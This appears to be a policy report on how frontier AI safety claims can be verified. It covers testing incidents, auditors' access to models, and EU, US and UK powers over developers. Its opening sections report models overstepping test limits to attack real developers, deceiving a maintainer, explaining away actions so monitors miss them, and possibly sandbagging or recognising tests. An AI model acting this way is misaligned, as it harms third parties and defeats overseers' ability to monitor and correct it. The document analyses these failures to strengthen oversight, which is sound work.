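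The problem appeared in more than one transcript. In the wider set of simulated challenges, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, although GPT-6 Astra often suspected a simulation, which makes its result hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 never tried in 500 runs, but it often kept going when the researchers had it take over the half-finished attack from July. The two results are not directly comparable because the July count includes preparations for an attack. Even so, GPT-5.5's record in the 500 runs was a poor guide to its behavior when it took over the July attack.

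UK AISI and Anthropic published their investigations on the same day in October and offered somewhat different explanations. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", because the model's bad arguments always favoured carrying on. For example, the model treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers use such assistants. Anthropic suggests "momentum", in which a model's own notes and earlier actions imply that its course has been approved. These explanations are still hypotheses, and both could be true.

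The two organisations also disagree about why newer Anthropic models attacked less, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Training may have improved the models, or they may have become better at recognising tests. UK AISI's researchers say they cannot confidently attribute the decrease to better training, so Anthropic would need other evidence to show that the newer models are safer.

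### What testers owe to everyone else

UK AISI accepts that its choices contributed to the incident. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the model to treat the task as unsolvable within its intended scope. The models had no instruction to keep away from real people, because earlier models had not seemed to need one. No system monitored the test as it ran. UK AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

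A tester has to assume that the model may behave badly. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), test environments have to prevent harm however the model behaves. That means limiting internet access, monitoring runs live and checking that the task has a legitimate solution. Clear instructions are worth adding, but the three attacks after the instruction "DO NOT ATTACK" show that they are not enough.

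UK AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and got help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. By 1 October it had made the promised changes and could resume most testing, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that it had also searched around 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour.

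Testers also have duties after an accident. UK AISI told GitHub and the people affected, published its findings and arranged for METR to review the incident independently. The review is especially useful because UK AISI was investigating an incident it had helped cause.

Private testers have had the same problem. Anthropic found a fourth break-in by its models after its first search, and all four happened in tests built by one outside partner. The partner told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that in one case, a model broke into a real website that had the same name as a made-up target company. Anthropic later widened its search to 481 million transcripts.

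Safer tests can also be less informative. Testing a model without internet access cannot reveal everything a criminal could do with it, so a test that finds no problems supports a narrower claim. Testers could make the tests somewhat more realistic by building convincing copies of sites like GitHub, but the models may notice that the sites are copies.

### Whether behaviour can prove the absence of a hidden aim

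In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (May 2026), Seth and Sankarapu of Lexsi Labs argue that even well-designed behavioural tests cannot verify that a model lacks something, such as a hidden objective or a tendency to deceive. A model that hides an objective throughout a test produces the same results as a model that never had one. More tests of the same kind cannot distinguish the two if the first model keeps hiding it.

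One review of 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks calls a safety claim "fragile" if nobody independent can reproduce the check, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the conclusion. A fragile claim may still be true. To see how common the problem is, the review compares the access to a model that each document's evidence seems to require with the access that evaluators such as METR and UK AISI usually get. It calls the difference the "audit gap".

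All seven examples the paper examines most closely had a gap. Singapore's AI Verify testing framework came closest to having none, because many of its claims concern things like bias, which a tester can measure from outputs. California's SB 53 got the worst rating because, in the paper's view, its claims about catastrophic risk require kinds of evidence that outside testers cannot yet routinely obtain.

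The argument's core logic is sound, but it applies fully only to a model that consistently hides its aims. Mythos 5 deceived the maintainer, yet its testers could read its reasoning and see what it was doing. A good behavioural test can find a tendency that emerges whenever a model gets stuck on a hard task. However, Järviniemi and colleagues warn that bad reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged one of the company's earlier incidents, because the model had explained away its actions.

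The claim that governments now demand this kind of proof is weaker. A law can require a company to assess a risk without requiring proof that the risk is zero, and SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose what they did. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that their ratings involve judgement. They checked only four of the 21 texts against the original wording and relied on secondary sources for the rest.

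The paper is also inconsistent about dangerous abilities. According to its main thesis, behavioural tests cannot establish limits on catastrophic capability, among other things, but according to its recommendations, such tests measure bounded capabilities well. Whether tests can establish these limits probably depends on how much effort goes into them. A model could deliberately do badly, but a tester who can retrain it and try many methods is more likely to detect this than one who asks 600 questions.

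Supporters of behavioural testing reply that regulators never get certainty. Aviation authorities approve aircraft based on probabilities, they argue, and AI regulators could do the same. Seth and Sankarapu answer that physics limits how an aircraft can fail, whereas nobody has a comparable account of how a frontier model can fail. This is a good reason to distrust claims that an AI system has a very small probability of failure, but not to ignore the evidence from tests.

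Their remedy is to look inside the model as well. One method uses a probe, a simple statistical tool that looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity. They cite work in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. At those rates, if 100 out of a million responses were deceptive, a probe would catch at most 99 of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 honest ones. An auditor could use a probe to decide where to look, but somebody would still have to check the flagged responses.

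Seth and Sankarapu therefore propose combining probes with two other checks. The auditor would disable parts of the model to see whether its behaviour changed as expected, and would compare the model before and after safety training. An independent body would set minimum standards beforehand, and the auditor would publish the result even if the checks failed. Because these methods are immature, they suggest starting with a voluntary trial. Secure computing systems can currently run some of the checks on models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights, but not all three on the largest frontier models.

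A developer could also train a model to pass the internal checks, or a probe could detect something that merely accompanies deception. Seth and Sankarapu consider this the most serious objection to their plan, and say that if the trial fails, governments should ask developers for narrower claims. That advice is useful even without the trial, because today an auditor can check the claim "We found no deception in these 10,000 tasks" but not the claim "the model does not deceive".

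### Claims that need documents and interviews

Many safety claims are about the company rather than the model, so testing the model's outputs will not show whether they are true. An auditor might need quite different evidence for each claim.

| Claim | What a model test can contribute | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model can find software flaws | One verified success is enough | Proof that the flaw is real |
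| The model does not materially help novices build a weapon | Evidence about its knowledge and its refusals | Trials with people; records of how hard the testers tried |
| The model has no hidden aims | A failure can disprove the claim; a pass is weak support | Training records; access to the model's internals |
| Thieves could not copy the model | Almost nothing | Security tests; access records; interviews with security staff |
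| Staff use new models only under supervision | Some evidence of what could go wrong | Usage logs; interviews with the staff who use the models |
| Managers will delay a launch if a test goes badly | Nothing | Minutes, emails and interviews about past decisions |

Claims about a company's own use of its models have become more pressing. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) notes that risks now emerge earlier, during development and before most outside testing begins.

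METR's investigation of Anthropic's incidents shows what this broader work requires. Anthropic agreed to give METR wide-ranging access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may also share confidential information with the investigators, so METR can ask why somebody made a decision, which a benchmark score would not show. The agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree.

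Documents and interviews can also be incomplete, because managers can leave awkward discussions out of the minutes and employees may be afraid to talk. But an auditor can compare what people say with emails, computer logs and test results, and a company would find it harder to falsify all of these consistently. An accurate benchmark score from the same company might not show the decision that mattered.

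### Whether these limits favour public or private testers

A thousand trials without a failure support an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, whether a government body or a private auditor runs them. A model that recognises a test may also behave the same way regardless of who set it. Testing accidents have happened under both arrangements.

Public bodies have an advantage with secret test questions. A government can keep one set for years and use it on every developer's models, while a private auditor may have only two or three clients. This advantage and access to classified information help governments substantially when they test models' knowledge of weapons.

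Private testers have an advantage when old tests are no longer useful, because several competing firms can try more ideas than one government office. Governments could get some of this benefit by comparing results with other countries' institutes, as members of the international network do.

Relying on one tester also has a practical drawback. After the July incident, UK AISI's highest-risk hacking tests stopped for about two months. British law did not require developers to wait for them, so the pause delayed no releases. If the law had made UK AISI the only approved tester, the government would have had to choose between delaying new models and allowing their release without testing. A second qualified tester, public or private, would have given it another option.

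## Access to models and legal power over developers

A second tester is only useful if it can examine the model too. In the United States and Britain, testers see what developers agree to show them, while the EU can fine a developer that refuses access. The depth of access determines which safety claims testers can check.

### What each level of access reveals

With black-box access, an auditor can check how a finished product responds, for example whether it refuses to help with a chemical weapon. But the auditor may not be able to tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer. The difference matters because a criminal who bypasses the filter may then get the model to help. The auditor also has to trust that the developer will give customers the same version.

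Grey-box access removes some of these doubts. The developer might switch off the filters, show the auditor the model's written reasoning or describe its training data. It might also reveal the probability the model gives to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), which lets the auditor calculate how likely a particular answer is. If the model gives each token in a five-token answer a 10% probability after the ones before it, the probability of the whole answer is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. An auditor who could only read the model's answers would need about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing this one. The calculation covers only that exact wording, though, and a model can give the same dangerous advice in many different words.

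With white-box access, an auditor can retrain the model on a subject to see whether it had knowledge that its answers didn't reveal, or calculate which small changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer most likely. The auditor can also compute a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the model on the developer's servers has the same fingerprint, customers are getting the weights that the auditor tested. The auditor needs access to the servers as well as the weights to make this comparison.

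Even white-box access reveals little about how the company behaves, so an auditor who has to check that also needs documents and staff interviews.

Deeper access to a model is not always worth the security risk. An auditor who only wants to check whether a product refuses certain requests can do so without the model's weights.

### Voluntary access in the United States

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, test their models. These were CAISI's first agreements. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), NIST would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover other frontier developers.

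CAISI partly closed the second gap in May 2026 by signing three new agreements, though Meta still had none. Axios reported that CAISI also renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and Trump's AI action plan. A new administration could therefore change the terms of government testing without asking Congress, but it needed the companies' consent.

The main weakness of the American system is that it depends on developers' consent. A developer can decline to sign, and nothing in the published descriptions suggests a penalty for leaving. Outsiders also can't easily tell who decides whether a new model is "major", or how long before release the developer must hand it over. If a developer gives CAISI a model two days before launch, CAISI technically has pre-release access but not enough time to draw out the model's full abilities.

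### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, Trump created a separate route for testing models' hacking abilities. The order, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability, with help from other agencies.
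2. The NSA director, after consulting other officials, determines when a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
5. The government and the developer together choose these partners, who use the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

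The 30 days are a maximum and end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. A developer could give the government access for only three days and still comply with the order. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release.

Breaking Defense (2026) argued that companies cannot opt out of NSA oversight, because the order directs the agency to build its benchmark whether or not they cooperate. This is true of any model that the NSA can buy or download like everyone else, but the order gives the agency no power to obtain an unreleased model.

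The choice of the NSA is unusual. The final decision rests with an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST, as Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out. The NSA knows far more about secret software flaws than NIST, so it is well placed to design the test. But a developer may not be able to see why its model crossed the threshold, and independent researchers cannot check whether the threshold is sensible.

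The Congressional Research Service says the process could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or the review was too short. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. Even if the process worked, the government would learn little about risks from biological weapons or deception, because the benchmark covers only hacking.

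The agencies finished close to the deadline. On 3 August, a White House official announced that the tests were final but did not immediately say what they measured or how the government would report the results, according to Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. The administration invited AI companies to discuss the tests the next day. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the administration had not released the framework or said when companies would start using it.

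Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because developers could train their models on published questions. Secrecy about the rest of the framework is harder to justify. Without making the benchmark easier to game, publishing how long the government has access to a model and who receives the results would let outsiders see whether a company had kept its side of the arrangement.

In October, the administration appeared to go further. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), a summary of other news reports, describes a new requirement, with no stated penalty, that AI companies promptly report safety incidents and repair the damage. This is probably not a legal duty. The White House can pressure companies that want its goodwill or contracts, but it could punish a company for not reporting an incident only if a law or contract required the report. The July FRONTIER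 bill would create a legal duty to report, but Congress has not passed it.

### What the European Union can demand

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission legal powers that CAISI and UK AISI lack. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these powers as a series of increasingly strong steps, backed by fines.

- **Information.** Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. It must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.
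- **Evaluation.** Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can test a model if the documents are not enough to show whether the developer is following the law, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing.
- **Measures.** Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can tell a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise binding.
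- **Fines.** Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a developer can pay up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The €15 million figure sets the maximum fine only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph estimates that the maximum for Google's parent company, Alphabet, would be more than €9 billion. The maximum is the same for denying the Commission access to a model as for breaking the Act's safety rules, so a developer cannot count on a smaller fine if it hides evidence.

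The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August, lets the Commission ask for a model's outputs, source code and weights, access to the servers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state while it is running. The Commission can ask for everything the developer's own employees can see. OpenAI's chief executive promised outside evaluators roughly the same access in September but did not fully deliver it in November. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the developer must not add restrictions that seriously get in the way.

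The Commission can also make a developer switch off any logging that would record the Commission's tests. This partly solves a problem that NIST faces, which is that a developer could copy NIST's unpublished questions if the model runs on the developer's computers. The Commission would still need a way to check that the logging was off.

The Commission's powers over people are weaker. It can ask a company written questions, and the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with it. But the Act's articles on general-purpose models do not mention interviewing employees or inspecting offices, which the Commission can do at large online platforms under the Digital Services Act. A Commission evaluator could therefore have a model's weights but no explicit right to question the engineer who trained it.

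Outside scientists can prompt the Commission to act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the Act created a panel of up to 60 independent experts, who can send the AI Office an alert about a model if a simple majority agrees. A third of the panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, although the AI Office can refuse. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of their models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

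### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

Most European testing should happen without any of these powers. The Act has a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can sign to show how they meet their duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the companies that have signed, while Meta refused. Christoph notes that companies that do not sign can expect more requests for information.

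Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their most powerful models, in addition to running their own tests. A developer can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been fully assessed. It can also do so if it looked for a suitable evaluator early enough, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment.

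Signatories also promise that, after release, they will give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators can then monitor the models after the first test is out of date.

The developer chooses these evaluators, so the European system starts out much like the arrangements that American companies prefer. But a regulator can read the results, judge them inadequate and order its own evaluation. This gives the developer more reason to pick a serious evaluator, since a weak report might lead to a second evaluation by a team with a legal right to access the weights.

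The second exception could apply often, because few organisations are qualified to test a frontier model. If all of them were busy, a developer could release its model without any outside test and still comply with the Code.

### Whether the AI Act covers a model in testing

The first big dispute over these powers concerns the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in summer 2026. According to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office found that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent them formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

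The European Commission could open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report covered in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies and had sent only requests for information. The Commission had apparently not yet used its power to demand access to a model in these cases.

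The EU's power to punish companies depends partly on what the AI Act covers. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market (SpringLex, 2024). Another provision exempts research, testing and development before release. Lawyers have therefore questioned whether the Act covers an AI agent that escapes during a test.

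The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". It is unclear whether this limit applies to an escaped agent, which acts in the real world even though its developer did not plan a real-world test. The people who spoke to Bloomberg argued instead that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that even a model that is never released to the public may fall under the Act. The Act's introductory text, which is not binding but helps courts interpret the rest, gives this some support. That text excludes models used purely internally, but only if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that writes code for a commercial product, or breaks into a European company's database, might fail these conditions.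 The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether their agents affected any organisations based in the EU.

A company that tests a model already on sale has a weaker case for exemption, because its duties to assess and reduce risk continue after release. Whether the exemption applies could therefore depend on which version escaped and when the company first sold it. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

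The dispute affects other companies too. On 18 September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a security test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The dispute also affects how much the EU can do before a model launches. Stan reported in August that the Commission could evaluate models before release, but a broad reading of the exemption would largely remove that power.

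If the developers win this argument, European law will start to apply to a model at about the point when some of the risk has already passed. The American SAFE AI draft would require a test before a company's own staff start using a model. The EU could amend the Act to cover internal use of very large models without burdening ordinary university research, because few universities can afford to train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations.

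### Britain's reliance on consent

UK AISI has no statutory power to demand a model, a document or an interview. The British government signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but these are not legally binding. Other British regulators have compulsory powers, but for other purposes. The Information Commissioner, for example, can demand information about a company's use of personal data, but that power would not help UK AISI find out whether a model can design a pathogen.

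The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but British law still gave UK AISI no power over model access in November 2026.

A government body can nevertheless evidently get good access to models and publish embarrassing findings without a legal right to do either. Developers voluntarily let UK AISI run its July hacking tests without their filters, and it was free to publish what Anthropic's Mythos 5 did.

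However, this record comes from developers that chose to cooperate. It can't show whether a company would do so if it had something serious to hide or if its owner disliked the British government. UK AISI could be missing the models that most need testing, and it would have no way to require access to them.

A legal power would also have limits. Britain could require access as a condition of selling a model there, but a developer might decide to stay out of the British market instead. The EU market is much bigger, so developers have more reason to comply with a similar requirement there. Britain could make complying more attractive by accepting tests that a developer had already done elsewhere, as long as UK AISI could see the full results.

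### Terms between the auditor and the developer

Once an auditor has access, the two sides still have to settle how the audit will work.

| Question | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who fixes the scope? | CAISI and the developer agree it; the NSA director decides which models qualify for hacking reviews | The Commission, which must explain its purpose | UK AISI and the developer agree it |
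| Can a developer refuse access? | Yes | Only by risking a fine | Yes |
| Can the tester stop a release? | No | The Commission, which includes the AI Office, can | No |
| How can a developer appeal? | The executive order creates no right to sue | It can reply to the findings and go to court | It has no binding decision to appeal against |

A developer that controls the scope of an audit can steer it away from the model's weakest point. For example, it might agree to a test of hacking ability but exclude the tools that make the model most effective at hacking. A regulator with complete control could demand far more access than it needs, which would greatly burden both sides. The European rule that access must suit a stated purpose is a sensible limit. A law could also list the risks that every audit must cover and let the auditor add others. The developer could object to a test in writing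 but not veto it.

Developers have good reasons to see a draft of an audit report, such as correcting its mistakes and fixing the flaws it describes before publication. But if only the developer sees the first version, the public can't tell how much the auditor softened its conclusions. The July FRONTIER bill would deal with this by requiring the auditor's report to go to the developer and the government at the same time. In the EU, a developer gets at least 21 days to comment in writing on preliminary findings before the Commission can fine it. An auditor could also publish a list of the changes a developer asked for, leaving out any dangerous details.

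Before the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must check the expert's security arrangements and ties to developers. The developer can object that an expert is not independent, but the Commission decides. If the case leads to preliminary findings, the developer can see the documents behind them with confidential parts removed. Normally, only named outside lawyers and specialists can see the unredacted file, so that one company does not learn another's secrets by defending itself.

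A developer's right to appeal matters most if an official can keep its product off the market. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. In an emergency, the Commission can block a model before opening formal proceedings if it has preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the law. This protects the public faster, but if the Commission is wrong, the developer bears the loss while it waits for a full hearing.

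Participation under the American order is voluntary, so a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can stop cooperating, but it cannot use the order to make a court examine the classified test. Ending cooperation could damage the developer's relations with one of its largest customers. The administration also has other tools, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June.

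### Whether the tester should also enforce the rules

Some people want one organisation to measure what a model can do and a different one to decide what happens to it. They argue that a developer will be more open with a tester that cannot punish it. If every awkward test result could lead to a fine, the company would have its lawyers review everything before the tester saw it. CAISI and UK AISI have both obtained models without their normal safeguards through cooperation alone.

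An organisation that both tests models and decides whether to act against them may also skew its tests to suit its decisions. An official who wants to block a model has a reason to look for a damning result, and one who wants to avoid a court case has a reason to find the evidence unclear. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises Executive Order 14409 on similar grounds. The NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake.

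The proposed remedy would use federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and have worked with the agencies. Their contracts limit outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would also publish criteria, which the order does not define, for choosing the trusted partners who get early access.

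This would give the NSA a useful second opinion on its benchmark, but it would do less to reassure people who distrust the government, because these centres depend on the Defense Department, which the NSA is part of.

The case for joining the two jobs is that testing may change nothing if the results have no consequences. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that such a review is not meaningful oversight. CAISI could find that a model gave novices substantial help with a weapon and tell the developer, who could still put the model on sale. Hatheway also doubts CAISI's independence because it describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

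Information can also get lost when one organisation hands test results to another. The people who ran a test might know that the grader was unreliable on half the questions, or that the model seemed to be deliberately underperforming, but an official who reads a two-page summary may not. If testers and decision-makers work together, the official can ask the testers about such problems.

Limited evidence supports the theory that developers are more open with testers that have no power over them. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which can recommend fines, but the Office found them insufficient. Anthropic gave METR, which cannot fine anyone, wide access to its transcripts and staff. These cases fit the theory, but the AI Office and METR were asking different questions, and the Office may have had higher standards. Openness is also less useful if the tester cannot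 act on what it learns and nobody else is required to.

Choosing who should verify safety claims is easier if the power to obtain evidence is separate from the power to punish. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents and can force companies to hand over evidence, but it cannot fine an airline or ground its aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration, part of the Department of Transportation, has those powers. The Transportation Secretary must respond in writing to the board's recommendations within 90 days.

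A government testing body could work the same way. It would have a legal right to the model, the documents and the staff, and a different official would decide on release. That official could reject a warning but would have to publish the reasons, with any dangerous details removed. Ninety days is too long for AI, so the deadline for responding might be two weeks. The safety board is independent of the department it advises, whereas CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose Secretary would decide on release under the SAFE draft. Unless Congress moved CAISI or protected its leadership, it would still answer to the official it was advising.

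## Whether it matters who pays and appoints the auditor

A legal right to see the evidence is of little use if the auditor has a reason not to report it. Under the White House accord and the July FRONTIER bill, the developer chooses its own outside auditor and would normally pay it too. Nobody has measured how much this distorts AI audits, because they are too new and too few. But other industries have used the same arrangement for decades, and economists ran a randomised trial in one of them.

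### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Under the original system, each factory hired a private firm, whose staff visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent their report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an audit system with strict rules. Auditors needed a licence, which they had to renew every two years and could lose for filing an inaccurate report. No audit firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. In practice, the regulator gave the reports only a cursory review because it did not trust them. Factories said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit,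 while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 for a typical textile plant. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

With the regulator's help, the researchers randomly divided 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat into two groups. In 2009 and 2010, 240 kept the old system and 233 used a new one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
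| Who paid | The factory | A central pool |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat checks | None that auditors expected | Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

The colleges also made surprise visits to some factories under the old system, to compare their own measurements with the auditors'. The auditors reported about 84% of readings as within the legal limits, but only about 56% of the colleges' readings were. The gap was widest for soot and dust from boiler chimneys. Auditors put 93% of these readings below the limit, most of them only just below, while 59% of the colleges' readings were above it.

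The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The factories also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

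The way the regulator penalized factories probably explains this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the factory or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases. When pollution was less than 50% over the limit, it did so in less than 10% of cases. More honest audits changed factories' behavior mainly where a bad result was likely to bring a penalty.

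### Which change made the difference

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. The package reduced both false reports and pollution, but any one part might have done little alone.

The evidence is weaker for two parts of the new system, the accuracy bonus and the repeat measurements. Auditors in the new system began reporting noticeably higher pollution at the start of the second year, when the researchers linked pay to accuracy. This suggests that the bonus helped, although there was no randomly chosen group without it that year for comparison. Some audit firms also became more accurate at factories under the old system after a college had repeated their measurements, which suggests that they feared being caught again.

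Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can pocket the extra money. If there are checks but factories choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in business.

The trial also shows that the old system was a bigger problem than the auditors' character. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Over the whole trial, a firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new system. This is encouraging for AI, which has too few qualified evaluators to replace the lenient ones.

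The Gujarat evidence suggests that licensing may not be enough, because auditors there already needed licences and could lose them. The July FRONTIER bill also relies heavily on licences and does not require the government to check IVOs' findings regularly.

The results from Gujarat are hard to apply to AI. A second team can measure a factory's soot again with the same instruments, but two teams testing a model for dangerous abilities may honestly disagree. Gujarat also had hundreds of factories and dozens of audit firms. Duflo and colleagues think auditors have more reason to protect their reputations in a market with few firms, but they add that American experience shows reputation is not enough without a regulator. They also followed the factories for only two years, so the auditors and the colleges had little time to start colluding.

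In 2015, Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state, using software so that factories, auditors and officials could not choose who audits whom. Factories pay for the audits again, but at a fixed price they cannot negotiate.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules in August 2025 that also require random assignment. However, the rules leave fees to later guidelines, and another clause still mentions audits that a project's owner assigns. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the system also needs pooled fees, rotation and repeat audits by regulators.

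### What extra government inspections achieved

The same economists ran another trial alongside the first, this time with government inspectors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that the regulator doubled its rate of inspections at some factories and chose the extra visits at random. The factories complied only slightly more often.

The extra visits found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections officials had chosen themselves. Officials visited half the factories less than once a year, but might visit the ones they expected to be dirtiest ten times. The researchers used the trial's data to build a model of the regulator's choices. In its simulations, an inspection officials chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one, even though the officials had poor information about pollution.

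Public inspectors can therefore be very useful if they know where to look, but hiring more achieves little if they don't. There are so few frontier developers that an AI inspector would need little time to choose a company. Choosing which of its models, safeguards or old test logs to examine would be harder, and an inspector who had followed the company for years would choose better than a newcomer.

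Neither trial compared public inspectors with private auditors on the same job. The first suggests that private auditors can become much more honest if their clients do not choose them and somebody checks their work, which weakens the argument that only civil servants can be trusted. The second supports letting officials decide where some of those checks take place.

### Boeing employees who checked Boeing's aircraft

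The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some Boeing employees to check the company's designs on the FAA's behalf. They answer to the FAA for this work, but Boeing pays them and decides on their promotions. The arrangement saves the FAA from hiring thousands of engineers, and Boeing's staff know the aircraft best.

The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. In both fatal crashes, a faulty sensor reading set it off and the pilots could not regain control. After an 18-month investigation, the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff found in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that the FAA's oversight structure created "inherent conflicts of interest" and that Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf had several times failed to alert it to possible safety problems. One of these employees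 raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA, Business Jet Traveler reported.

Boeing also withheld the result of a simulator test in which one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to the MCAS software, compared with the four seconds assumed in federal guidelines. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

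FAA managers were also at fault. The investigators found that they had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). The experts were public employees who had reached their conclusions independently, but their managers still gave way to Boeing.

Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve each new employee for this role and making it illegal for Boeing's managers to interfere with their work. The pressure did not stop immediately. According to a later Senate Commerce Committee document based on whistleblowers' accounts, the FAA office overseeing Boeing was still investigating it.

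Aviation, like AI, has few manufacturers, and they employ many of the leading experts. The internal safety teams that the White House accord asks for would be in a similar position to Boeing's authorised employees, except that they would not formally answer to a regulator. They would also have more room for judgement, because AI has far fewer established standards. An AI law that relied on such teams would need to give them a direct and protected way to report to the government.

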